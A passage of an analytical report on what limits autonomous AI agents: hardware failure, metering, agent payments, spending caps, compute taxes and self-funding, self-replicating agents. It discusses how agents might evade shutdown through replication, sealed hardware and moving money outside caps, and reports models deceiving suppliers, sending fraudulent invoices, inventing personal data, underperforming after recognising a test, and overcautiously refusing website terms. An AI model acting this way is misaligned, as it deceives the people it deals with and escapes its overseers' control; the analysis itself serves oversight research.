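Titan's record is consistent with the lowest rate. If 95% of chips survive three years, 66% of eight-chip servers will still have all their chips working. Meta's 9% a year is slightly worse than the highest rate, since it would leave 47% of servers with all eight chips working after one year if every failure were permanent. A constant rate does not account for ageing, which would speed up the decline in later years, or for the tendency of a few bad machines to cause most of the failures, which would slow the decline once those machines had dropped out.

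At the middle failure rate, a single hidden server has about a three-in-four chance of lasting a year. The chance is probably lower in a hot workshop.

A cluster of 12,500 servers that each run a separate copy of a model would shrink gradually, to about 9,200 servers after one year and 2,700 after five. If it started with 20% more servers than it needed, it would keep its full capacity for about seven months.

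Training would suffer much sooner. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would hit its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average (five years divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes). Some designs also split each calculation across a group of chips. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) finds that with groups of 64, losing 0.1% of chips leaves 94% of a cluster usable. At the middle failure rate, if each group consisted of eight servers that all had to work, only 9% of groups would be complete after a year without repair.

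The assumption about power, network and cooling is the most generous. Cui and colleagues list eight outages of the whole Illinois system, none caused by faulty AI chips. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. The six that did not come from maintenance average one every 142 days. If one in four of those needed somebody on site, an unattended data centre would stop completely after about 19 months on average, with most of its chips still working. It would probably stop earlier, because the Illinois staff were also fixing small faults before they became large ones.

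Refusing to repair machines is far too slow to stop an agent in an emergency, and it is hard to direct at a particular agent. An agent that rents its server benefits from the repairs the host makes for all its customers, and if the server fails anyway, the agent can rent another. An agent with its own machine and some money could hire a technician who didn't know who the customer was. However, the need for repairs would limit how long agents could keep running if human cooperation stopped everywhere at once.

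### Machines that repair and build machines

That limit would disappear if machines could replace broken parts, manufacture new ones and build the factories for both.

Replacing parts looks like the easiest job to automate. Racks are uniform, technicians often swap whole modules, and owners could redesign the modules to suit a robot's gripper. Even without new parts, robots would greatly slow the loss of capacity by salvaging old ones. Suppose each permanent failure ruins one of a server's eight chips, and a robot moves the other seven to servers that need them. At the middle failure rate, a cluster would then lose about 0.3% of its capacity a month instead of 2.5%, and would have 83% left after five years instead of 22%. These figures don't allow for ageing. The cluster would also need something to maintain its pumps, switches and batteries.

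According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. Robots are still some way from changing a module in a crowded rack without damaging its neighbours, which demands more precision and tolerates fewer mistakes. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks the obstacle has been the lack of a cheap way to control the machines, rather than their precision. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder argues that an AI that could do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot.

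Binder expects the change to be fast once such an AI exists. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour would save its price in wages in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Factories could then multiply without waiting for a new generation of workers.

Binder estimates how quickly an economy could grow using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simplified economy that makes only machinery, if every $100 of machinery produces additional machinery at a rate of $69 a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year.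 Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

The calculation applies to an economy that already has its robots. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Even by this estimate, agents would still need factories run by people for some years after AI reached human level.

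Chips are the strongest reason to expect a longer wait. Barnett calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. One missing machine or chemical can also hold up a whole plant. Binder's tables date from 2017, before any foundry used EUV lithography in volume, and they show how much a chip plant spends on equipment but not how long a newcomer would need to learn to build it. Binder also multiplies the price of chips by ten, which tests whether they are too expensive but doesn't address the worry that for years nobody outside the present supply chain could make them at any price.

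History may be a poor guide here, because human engineers set the pace in those decades and Binder is asking what happens when AI can do their work. Machines also would not need the best chips. Older processes are easier to master and would still produce chips that can run a model, though more slowly and with more electricity. Binder answers a related objection by arguing that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, output could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That argument is persuasive about growth but less so about control, because the people doing the remaining tasks could still refuse.

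Robots that can maintain existing data centres therefore seem likely to arrive well before an industry that can replace its own chips. In Binder's scenario, investors fund the robots and the plants because they are profitable, so people would own them at first. Agents would no longer depend on human technicians, but they would still depend on the owners, who would decide where the new chips went.

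## Prices, budgets and metering

Chip owners usually want to rent out their chips, and they charge by the hour, the token or the operation. These charges can stop a program without anybody deciding to stop it, because the computing ends when the money runs out. Computer scientists proposed managing software this way decades before AI agents existed, although they wanted to use machines efficiently rather than to make programs safe.

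### Programs that pay rent

*Markets and Computation* (1988), by the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a system in which the owners of machines charge programs for memory and processor time. Programs pass these costs on to the programs or people they serve, so the final user pays for everything. Miller and Drexler called this agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

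*Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), a companion paper, sets out the rules. Landlords own the memory and set rents by auction. A program can charge others for each use, or charge them a retainer for staying available. If no one pays for a program, it can't pay its rent, and the landlord evicts it. Landlords also evict rings of useless programs that each keep the next one in memory, because a ring with no outside income eventually runs out of money for rent. However, if no other program bids for the space, the rent is zero and nothing has to be evicted.

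Selling processor time is harder, because a program has to be running to raise its bid. If the price stays above its first bid, the program never runs again. Drexler and Miller solve this by letting bids rise automatically while programs wait. Suppose program A's bid rises by 2 cents a second, and program B has a fixed bid of 7 cents. After five seconds A's bid is 10 cents, so A wins and pays 7, the second-highest bid. But if A has only 6 cents in its account, the auction replaces its rising bid with a fixed bid of 6 cents, and B runs instead.

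Charging for processor time also removes a reward for copying. Many computers give each running program an equal turn, so a program that shares a machine with nine others gets a tenth of the processor's time. If it makes 90 copies of itself, it and its copies together get 91%. In Miller and Drexler's market, every copy must pay for its own time, so copying is worthwhile only if the copies earn more than they cost.

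Drexler and Miller expected eviction to make the contents of a computer more useful overall, because a program's income reflects its value to its users. That is reasonable inside a computer, where, as they point out, a program's activities need not affect anyone who has not consented. It doesn't hold for an AI agent with access to email and payment systems, because the agent's income reflects its value to those who pay it but not the harm it does to others.

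The scheme also needs a software layer that enforces the rules and that programs cannot bypass. *Markets and Computation* warns that code running below such a layer can ignore it. An agent that had taken over a cloud company's billing system could ignore the rules in the same way.

### Gas on Ethereum

The Ethereum network charges for computing in units called gas. Many computers repeat every calculation on the network, so one program that never finished could tie them all up. According to Ethereum's guide *Gas and fees*, the charges deter people from flooding the network, and a compulsory limit on each transaction stops endless loops. The process works as follows:

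1. The network's rules give each operation a price in gas.
2. The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use, and must have enough money to pay for all of it.
3. The network counts the gas as the program runs.
4. If the program finishes, the sender pays only for the gas it used. If it reaches the limit first, it halts and the network undoes its changes, but the sender still pays.

The fee is the amount of gas used multiplied by the gas price, which consists of a base fee and an optional tip. Blocknative, a company that sells tools for Ethereum, puts a simple transfer of money at 21,000 gas. At a price of 20 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency), that comes to 0.00042 ether. If a faulty program repeats a 500-gas step endlessly and the transaction has a limit of 100,000 gas, the transaction itself uses 21,000 and the program halts after 158 repetitions. At the same gas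 price, the sender pays 0.002 ether.

The base fee also responds to demand. It rises by up to 12.5% after each full block of transactions, so six full blocks in a row roughly double it.

Gas is about as strict as metering can be, because every computer on the network enforces it and no program can run on credit. But it covers only what happens on the network. A large AI model is too big to run there, so an agent does its reasoning on ordinary chips and uses Ethereum, if at all, to hold and move money. Someone other than the agent can also pay for the gas. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, advertises free gas on the company's own network, Base, so that agents can run continuously.

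### Paying for each request

Agents can now pay for ordinary web services in a similar way. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required" in the 1990s, but nobody settled how to use it. Coinbase's x402 protocol does. Coinbase and Cloudflare's *x402* describe the same sequence:

1. The agent requests something, such as a web page, a database search or an answer from a model.
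2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, usually through a company called a facilitator, and does the work.
5. The facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the gas, and the server sends the result.

Nearly all payments are in USDC, a stablecoin (digital money that keeps a fixed value against the dollar). The agent does not need an account with the seller. An agent with an empty wallet cannot get past the second step, whereas one billed monthly could run up a large debt before anybody noticed.

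Sellers can also let a buyer authorise a maximum payment and then charge only for what the buyer uses, much like a blockchain gas limit, but very few do. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 259 listed services offering this option, 185 of them from a single address that had never settled a payment.

Even so, large companies have backed x402. Coinbase handed it to a new x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

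### How much agents spend

Published figures for the x402 protocol differ widely. In April, Genfinity (2026) cited the protocol's website for a figure of 75 million transactions worth $24.24 million in the previous 30 days. A news report that LCX (2026) reposted in July gave nearly the same numbers for the previous 30 days, so the website's figures were probably out of date by then.

Three independent counts are more useful. Ling and colleagues examined Base, where most of the payments take place. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, also covered two other networks. Visa commissioned a count that leaves out tests and payments people make to themselves to inflate the figures.

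| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | Sep 2025 – Jun 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, three networks | May 2025 – Sep 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa, adjusted | May 2025 – Apr 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

If the website's figure had been right in both April and July, those two months would account for about $48 million of the $52.7 million that Hodge found over roughly 16 months.

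Most payments on Base were not ordinary purchases. Ling and colleagues classify 21% of them as fictitious because the money went back to the payer or circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed inside groups of linked wallets. Payments worth at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the main catalogue.

Free gas helps to explain the flood of payments among closed groups of wallets. Facilitators could have recorded all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each, and whoever generated the payments paid none of it. Ethereum charges for gas to deter such flooding. Drexler and Miller predicted that unpriced resources would encourage parasites. The closed groups of wallets resemble the rings of useless programs they described, except that nobody charges the wallets rent.

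Much of the genuine trade may not involve agents either, since an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Of that, between $154,000 and $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like the work of agents. The tests flag buyers whose payments vary in size, so they could miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing.

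Hodge puts agents' current spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The higher figure is about $367 a day, less than the $576 daily rent for the eight-chip server priced earlier. Per-request payment therefore meters very little of the computing that agents use today. Almost all of it must go through ordinary accounts, where budgets and billing limits control spending.

### Spending caps

An owner who gives an agent money usually wants to limit how much it can lose. In Coinbase's wallets for agents, the owner can cap spending per transaction and per session, and Coinbase keeps the secret key where the agent cannot read it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, announced a similar product in August 2026. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an Account Wallet for the owner and Virtual Wallets for agents, each with its own allowance, list of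 approved sellers and maximum payment. A person has to approve anything above the cap, but Fortune (2026) notes that the limits are optional. At launch, customers could only reserve a wallet name.

Papper points out that an owner has less to worry about when an agent can spend $10 than when it can spend $1,000. At the rental price used earlier, $10 buys 25 minutes on an eight-chip server and $1,000 buys almost 42 hours. If the agent goes wrong, or someone tricks it into overspending, the owner loses no more than the spending cap.

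How well a cap works depends on what the agent can do with the money. Coinbase says that in one version of its wallet, the agent can pay only for x402 services and cannot change its limits, add funds or send money to other addresses. In Coinbase's command-line version, an agent can also send money and trade, within a limit for each session. An agent that sent $10 to a wallet of its own in each of 100 sessions would have $1,000 outside the cap. Limits over longer periods would slow these transfers. Circle, which issues USDC, requires an owner who sets a general limit to cap spending per payment, day, week and month. It confirms changes with a code sent by email, which works as a check only if the agent cannot access that mailbox.

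All these caps work only if the owner, or the company running the wallet, controls the money. Once customers pay an agent directly, into a wallet whose key the agent holds, the owner's cap does not apply to that income. Coinbase seems to regard this independence as a selling point, since Reppel and Nickerson promote agents that earn money, buy their own compute and create "self-sustaining machine economies".

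A cap also protects the owner much better than it protects anyone else. The $10 cap limits the owner's loss, but an agent could use 25 minutes of computing to break into a company and cause damage worth millions. Outsiders are also unlikely to detect this from the agent's payments. Hodge notes that agents' purchases are too small to trigger most checks on large payments, and too frequent for checks based on how often people buy things to work.

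### A tax on two agents

A government could raise the price of compute for everyone by taxing it. Whether the tax would stop harmful agents depends on how much they earn.

Suppose one agent answers questions about welfare benefits for a small charity, which can afford to pay it $30 a day. Another sends fake invoices to small businesses and collects $400 a day. Each uses $25 of compute a day and has no other costs. Assume for now that the host passes the whole tax on to its customers.

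| Tax on compute | Daily cost of compute | Benefits agent is left with | Invoice agent is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25.00 | $5.00 | $375.00 |
| 3% | $25.75 | $4.25 | $374.25 |
| 30% | $32.50 | −$2.50 | $367.50 |
| 1,500% | $400.00 | −$370.00 | $0 |

A 30% tax on compute shuts down the benefits agent unless the charity finds another $2.50 a day, but it takes only 2% of the invoice agent's profit. The tax would have to exceed 1,500% to make the fraud unprofitable, and that rate would also stop every honest agent that earned less than 16 times its compute costs.

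The result would be reversed if the harmful agent were the poor one, as some are, particularly those that do a little harm many times. An agent that sends 100,000 junk emails a day and makes $50 from them earns a twentieth of a cent per message. A charge of one cent per message would cost it $1,000 a day and put it out of business. But if the invoice agent needed only 200 well-aimed emails to make its $400, the same charge would cost it $2. Prices are therefore quite good at stopping floods of low-value activity, which is what gas is for, but poor at stopping profitable crime. They also don't stop an agent whose owner is willing to lose money, such as a government paying for sabotage.

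In the short run, a compute tax might not stop either agent. The world's stock of chips changes slowly, and owners would rather cut their prices than leave chips idle. Electricity was only about 3% of the rent in the earlier example, so owners could cut prices a lot and still cover their power bills. If the host lowered its price from $25 to $19.23, a 30% tax would bring it back to $25, and neither agent would pay more. The tax would first reduce chip owners' profits. They would then buy fewer chips, and over several years compute would become scarcer and more expensive. That would slow the growth of agents as a whole, which some governments might want, but the poorest agents would still be the first unable to pay.

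### Proposals to tax automation

Proposals of this kind have mostly aimed to raise money or protect workers. In 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested that governments tax robots that take people's jobs, partly to slow automation. The economist Lawrence Summers objected that robots are hard to distinguish from other labour-saving technology, such as airline check-in kiosks, and that taxing them would discourage investment that makes a country richer. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a tax of about 3% on AI companies' income from the use of their models. Such a tax could raise a lot of money if the industry kept growing, but it would not stop either agent in the example above.

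A tax high enough to restrain agents would give people a strong reason to avoid it. They could rent chips in a country without the tax, or run downloadable models on their own chips, where no sale takes place. To tax that private use, authorities would have to meter privately owned machines or tax chips at purchase. Better software would also weaken the tax's effect. Barnett's slowest estimate was that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3-fold each year. If the compute needed to run one fell at the same rate, the savings would offset a 30% tax in about three months.

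Collecting the tax through agents' payments would be difficult too. European sellers have to work out value added tax from the buyer's location, and AI Central notes that they have no obvious way to do this when the buyer is an anonymous wallet. It may also be unclear who should pay the tax. Visa says that responsibility for a bad purchase might fall on the person who gave the agent its task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model or the merchant. A tax office could face the same uncertainty.

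A narrower tax on automated participation would charge agents, but not people, for actions such as opening an account or sending a message. The authorities would first have to tell agents apart from ordinary programs. Hodge had a complete public record of the payments, yet the higher estimate of the agents' share was more than 12 times the lower one. A charge per agent would also encourage owners to run several tasks through one agent. A charge per message or request is easier to apply because it can cover everyone, but then people pay it too.

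A government could set the tax according to the harm each agent does only if somebody found out which agent was sending the fake invoices. It could then charge that agent 1,500% and the benefits agent nothing, but anyone who knew which agent was responsible could close its account instead.

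## Agents that pay their own running costs

Budgets and prices stop an agent only when it runs out of money. An agent with paying customers may be able to keep buying compute after its owner stops supporting it, and perhaps buy more for copies of itself. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues described what such an agent would need and argued that people could soon build one.

### From tool to self-sovereign agent

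Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without a person watching in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money and compute to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods, tools or code when conditions change.

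They expect agents to acquire these properties over four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold its own money and earn at least as much as it spends | The host shuts down its machine, or a platform closes an account it needs, however much money it has |
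| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and transfer its keys, memory and instructions to them | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start, or its way of earning stops working |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own methods and code | Several suppliers act together, or it can no longer earn enough anywhere |

An agent can skip a level. The malicious agent that Symantec caught ran on other people's systems at their expense, so it didn't need to earn money to spread. The levels also leave out who controls the model. If a level 4 agent sends its queries to a private model, the model's developer can still stop every copy of the agent by blocking their queries. To escape that control, an agent needs weights it can copy or several interchangeable model providers.

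Developers may also want to keep some control so they can collect the profits. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy can keep its own earnings, all copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. A developer with a shared wallet can halt the copies by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

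### Covering the costs

Written as a formula, the threshold for a self-funding agent is:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a day. C_op is its operating cost over the same period, which is the total spent on inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Inference is usually the largest running cost for an agent that uses a leading model. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The newsletter Latent Space measured the model's speed at 33 tokens a second. At that rate, an agent that runs continuously would cost about $6 an hour, or $144 a day.

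Suppose an agent uses such a model for four hours a day and attempts ten small jobs. Clients accept two of them and pay $20 for each.

| Daily item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference | $24 |
| Outside tools | $4 |
| Server and storage | $2 |
| Transaction fees | $1 |
| Failed attempts | $5 |
| **Total cost** | **$36** |
| **Expected revenue (10 × 0.2 × $20)** | **$40** |

The agent makes an average profit of $4 a day. If clients accepted only one job in six, its expected daily revenue would fall to $33.33 and it would lose an average of $2.67 a day.

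Even an agent that meets the condition can go broke, because the condition is about averages. The agent in the example sells nothing on about one day in nine. If it starts with $50, it has roughly an even chance of running out of money at some point. If it starts with $500, the chance is well below 1%.

An agent that runs out of money need not stop permanently. On iLands, for example, it only pauses. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by sending it money, provided somebody has kept its files. A gift from an admirer can therefore fund an agent just as a customer's payment can.

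### Replacing copies faster than hosts remove them

Level 3 depends on a second condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities remove copies. If each copy starts 0.20 new copies a day and the removal rate is 0.25, the population shrinks by about 5% a day:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((0.20 − 0.25)t)

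If the rate at which agents are lost exceeds the rate at which they copy themselves by 0.05 per day, their population halves about every 14 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.05). A population of 1,000 would fall to about 500 in two weeks and to a single copy in about four and a half months. If the two rates were reversed, the population would double about every 14 days.

A small population of agents can die out even when copies start faster than they are removed. If each copy starts new ones at an average rate of 0.25 a day and is removed at random at a rate of 0.20 a day, a population that begins with one copy has an 80% chance of dying out, because somebody may remove that copy before it has multiplied. With ten copies at the start, the chance falls to 11%. Hosts therefore gain a lot by acting while an agent has only a few copies.

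The two conditions are connected, because a new copy costs money. Suppose it takes $40 to open accounts, rent a server and give the copy a small reserve. The agent in the example saves $4 a day, so it can afford one copy every ten days, and λ_spawn is 0.10. Hosts could shrink the population by removing copies in less than ten days on average. They could take longer if the copies competed for the same clients and each earned less. If an agent saved $40 a day, it could afford a new copy every day, and hosts would have to remove copies in less than a day on average.

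Treating removals as separate events probably makes a population of these agents look harder to eliminate than it is. If 1,000 copies rent from one cloud company or use the same private model, one decision can stop all of them. Copies spread over 20 hosts and running a downloadable model would be much harder to remove.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment can protect an agent's money from its host and from the person who launched it. It generally works as follows:

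1. The chip encrypts the memory that the program uses, with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm which program is running.
3. The program creates the secret key to its wallet inside the encrypted memory and never reveals it.

Hu and Fangting note that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the key, inspect the agent's state or sign payments in its place. A developer who launched an agent this way could not empty its wallet unless the program allowed it.

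If such an agent runs on a single machine, the host can stop it by switching the machine off, so their claim that nobody involved can stop it is too strong in that case. Switching the machine off also makes the agent's money inaccessible if no other sealed chip or backup holds the wallet key. Sealed hardware mainly prevents people from seizing or altering an agent.

The signed fingerprint can also help people control agents. Before renting an agent a server, a host could demand proof that the agent runs a program with a fixed spending limit.

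### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became famous in 2024 as an AI that had made millions. Very little of that wealth was payment for work. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its posts then inspired a stranger to launch a memecoin, a token that people buy mostly because others are buying it, and supporters sent some of the tokens to the chatbot's wallet. Qu and colleagues call Truth Terminal a partial form of self-sovereign agent. That seems generous, because it relied on gifts, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept it running and screened its posts.

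Spore.fun, which also began in 2024, automated more of the process. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run in sealed hardware, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and breed successors. Some lines survived and others died out. The descendants began to behave differently from one another, partly because of what they encountered on social media. Phala, which rents out sealed hardware, hosted the project, and token speculators paid for it. The project's developers wrote the rules under which agents could reproduce.

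The project showed that software can hold money and launch successors under market pressure. It is weak evidence that agents can cover their running costs, because speculators buy in the hope of a higher price and can all leave at once. Qu and colleagues say that most projects of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically memecoins, and that a change in a platform's policy can end that income.

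In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. An agent in the experiment stops running when its wallet is empty. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports Wen's view that AI now has enough intelligence but lacks permission, because the internet is designed for human users. Wen's solution was Conway Terminal, which lets agents act online and pay through the x402 protocol.

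Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that putting more distance between people and AI is bad for the world. He argued that Ethereum's purpose is to free people, who gain nothing from an AI that acts independently of them. He also pointed out that the supposedly sovereign agents relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could cut them off. A person also had to put the first money into the wallet. Wen's announcement described what the software was meant to do but did not show that any agent had covered its costs.

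### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. Its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a professional delivered. An agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

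When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leaderboard does not yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current agents may well do better.

The professionals' work was worth $632.60 per project on average. If agents could charge that price, and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, their expected revenue would compare with the testers' spending limits like this:

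| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Opus 4.8 comes out slightly ahead of Fable 5 because it is cheaper, even though it succeeds about half as often. Agents often stopped below the limit, so Fable 5 might also have made a profit. But a few expensive projects raise the average price. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt.

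These calculations also leave out the need to find work. The index excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the index's tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could replace whole professions. A freelancer whose clients rejected five out of six jobs would soon have trouble getting more work.

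### Simulated and real shops

Running a business requires finding customers and suppliers as well as doing the work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, finds suppliers by email and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

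In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. The models do not pay for their own inference. A run produces 60–100 million output tokens on average, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 at Astra's price and leave a profit of at least $10,000 before the cost of input tokens. The best model therefore meets the break-even condition in the simulation.

Some of that profit may come from conduct that real suppliers would not tolerate. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A model can also do badly because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark's paper,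 suspected traps everywhere and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and came 12th.

Real shops have been less profitable. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop for Anthropic's staff, who talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. The shop lost money overall in the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It did better in the second, with newer models and better instructions, but people still stocked the shelves and Anthropic supplied the model. In another trial, two agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

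These early shops used older models. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test of seven more recent ones. Each had $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address, a way to take card payments and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and Bottleneck Labs paid another $2,800 for inference, or roughly $133 per agent per day.

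Two of the agents began sending spam and then invoices for work nobody had ordered. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 after an email provider blocked its messages. In its reasoning, the model described the invoices as a legitimate way to sell to people who had already received a free report. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had 15 agents think up businesses and run them in the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each agent began on 30 November with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required products that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

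| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 excluding inference costs. Astra ranked first because it did the least. Its advertising came to only $65 for each business. It would not agree to any website's terms of service for the businesses it ran, and it lost paying customers by reading the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

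These agents had much of the permission that Wen thought was missing, but they still could not make a profit. However, the test was very short, and a business run by a person would probably also lose money in its first few days, because it has to pay for advertising before it has repeat customers.

### Whether one profitable niche is enough

Qu and colleagues anticipated the objection that agents cannot earn enough to support themselves. They accept it for the near term, but reply that an agent needs only one narrow kind of work that pays, rather than general business skill, and can stay idle the rest of the time. As models become cheaper, more kinds of work will cover an agent's running costs.

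The best case for this reply in the recent results is Rescheck Desk, one of Fable 5.2's businesses, which sold energy-code reports to builders. It spent about $450 and took in $316, for a loss of $134. Across its businesses, Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for businesses that people run. At the 4% rate, Rescheck Desk would have taken in about $744 for the same spending, for a profit of $294. Inference at the rate in the Bottleneck Labs test would have cost about $428 over the 77 hours, turning that profit into a loss of $134. With a model at half the price, the business would have been profitable.

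Qu and colleagues cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent that earned this much each week and ran on MiniMax M2.5 full time would have about $32 a week left for all its other costs. The earnings figure is weak evidence because it covers one good week and comes from the agent's owner, but the example shows how little revenue a cheap agent needs.

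Finding a profitable niche is harder. The Remote Labor Index suggests that profitable work exists, since current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. But an agent has to know which of its work is good enough to sell. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI to evaluate the projects, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. An agent that judged its own work as poorly would choose unprofitable jobs and deliver bad work.

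A profitable niche may not last, because anyone can run the same model and offer the same service. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of the compute. An agent could still break even at that price, but it would have no money left to cover a week of losses or pay for a new copy of itself, so it could meet the break-even condition but fail the persistence condition.

An agent could cover its running costs much more easily through fraud than through honest business. Qwen 3.8's inference in the Bottleneck Labs test would have cost about $400 if it used a seventh of the total. It could have covered that bill if strangers had paid just over 3% of its invoices by value. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into crime for this reason. The objection that agents cannot support themselves is therefore strong for honest businesses in late 2026, but much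 weaker for agents that cheat.

Either kind of agent still needs accounts. *Much Ado About Autonomy* argues that agents borrow their credentials and identity from people. This fits all the business tests, because the testers provided the bank accounts. When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one, but Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. The paper also argues that only people can decide what an agent should pursue. Andon Labs' test contradicts this, since the models chose their own products and customers.

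## Identity checks and cut-offs by cloud and payment companies

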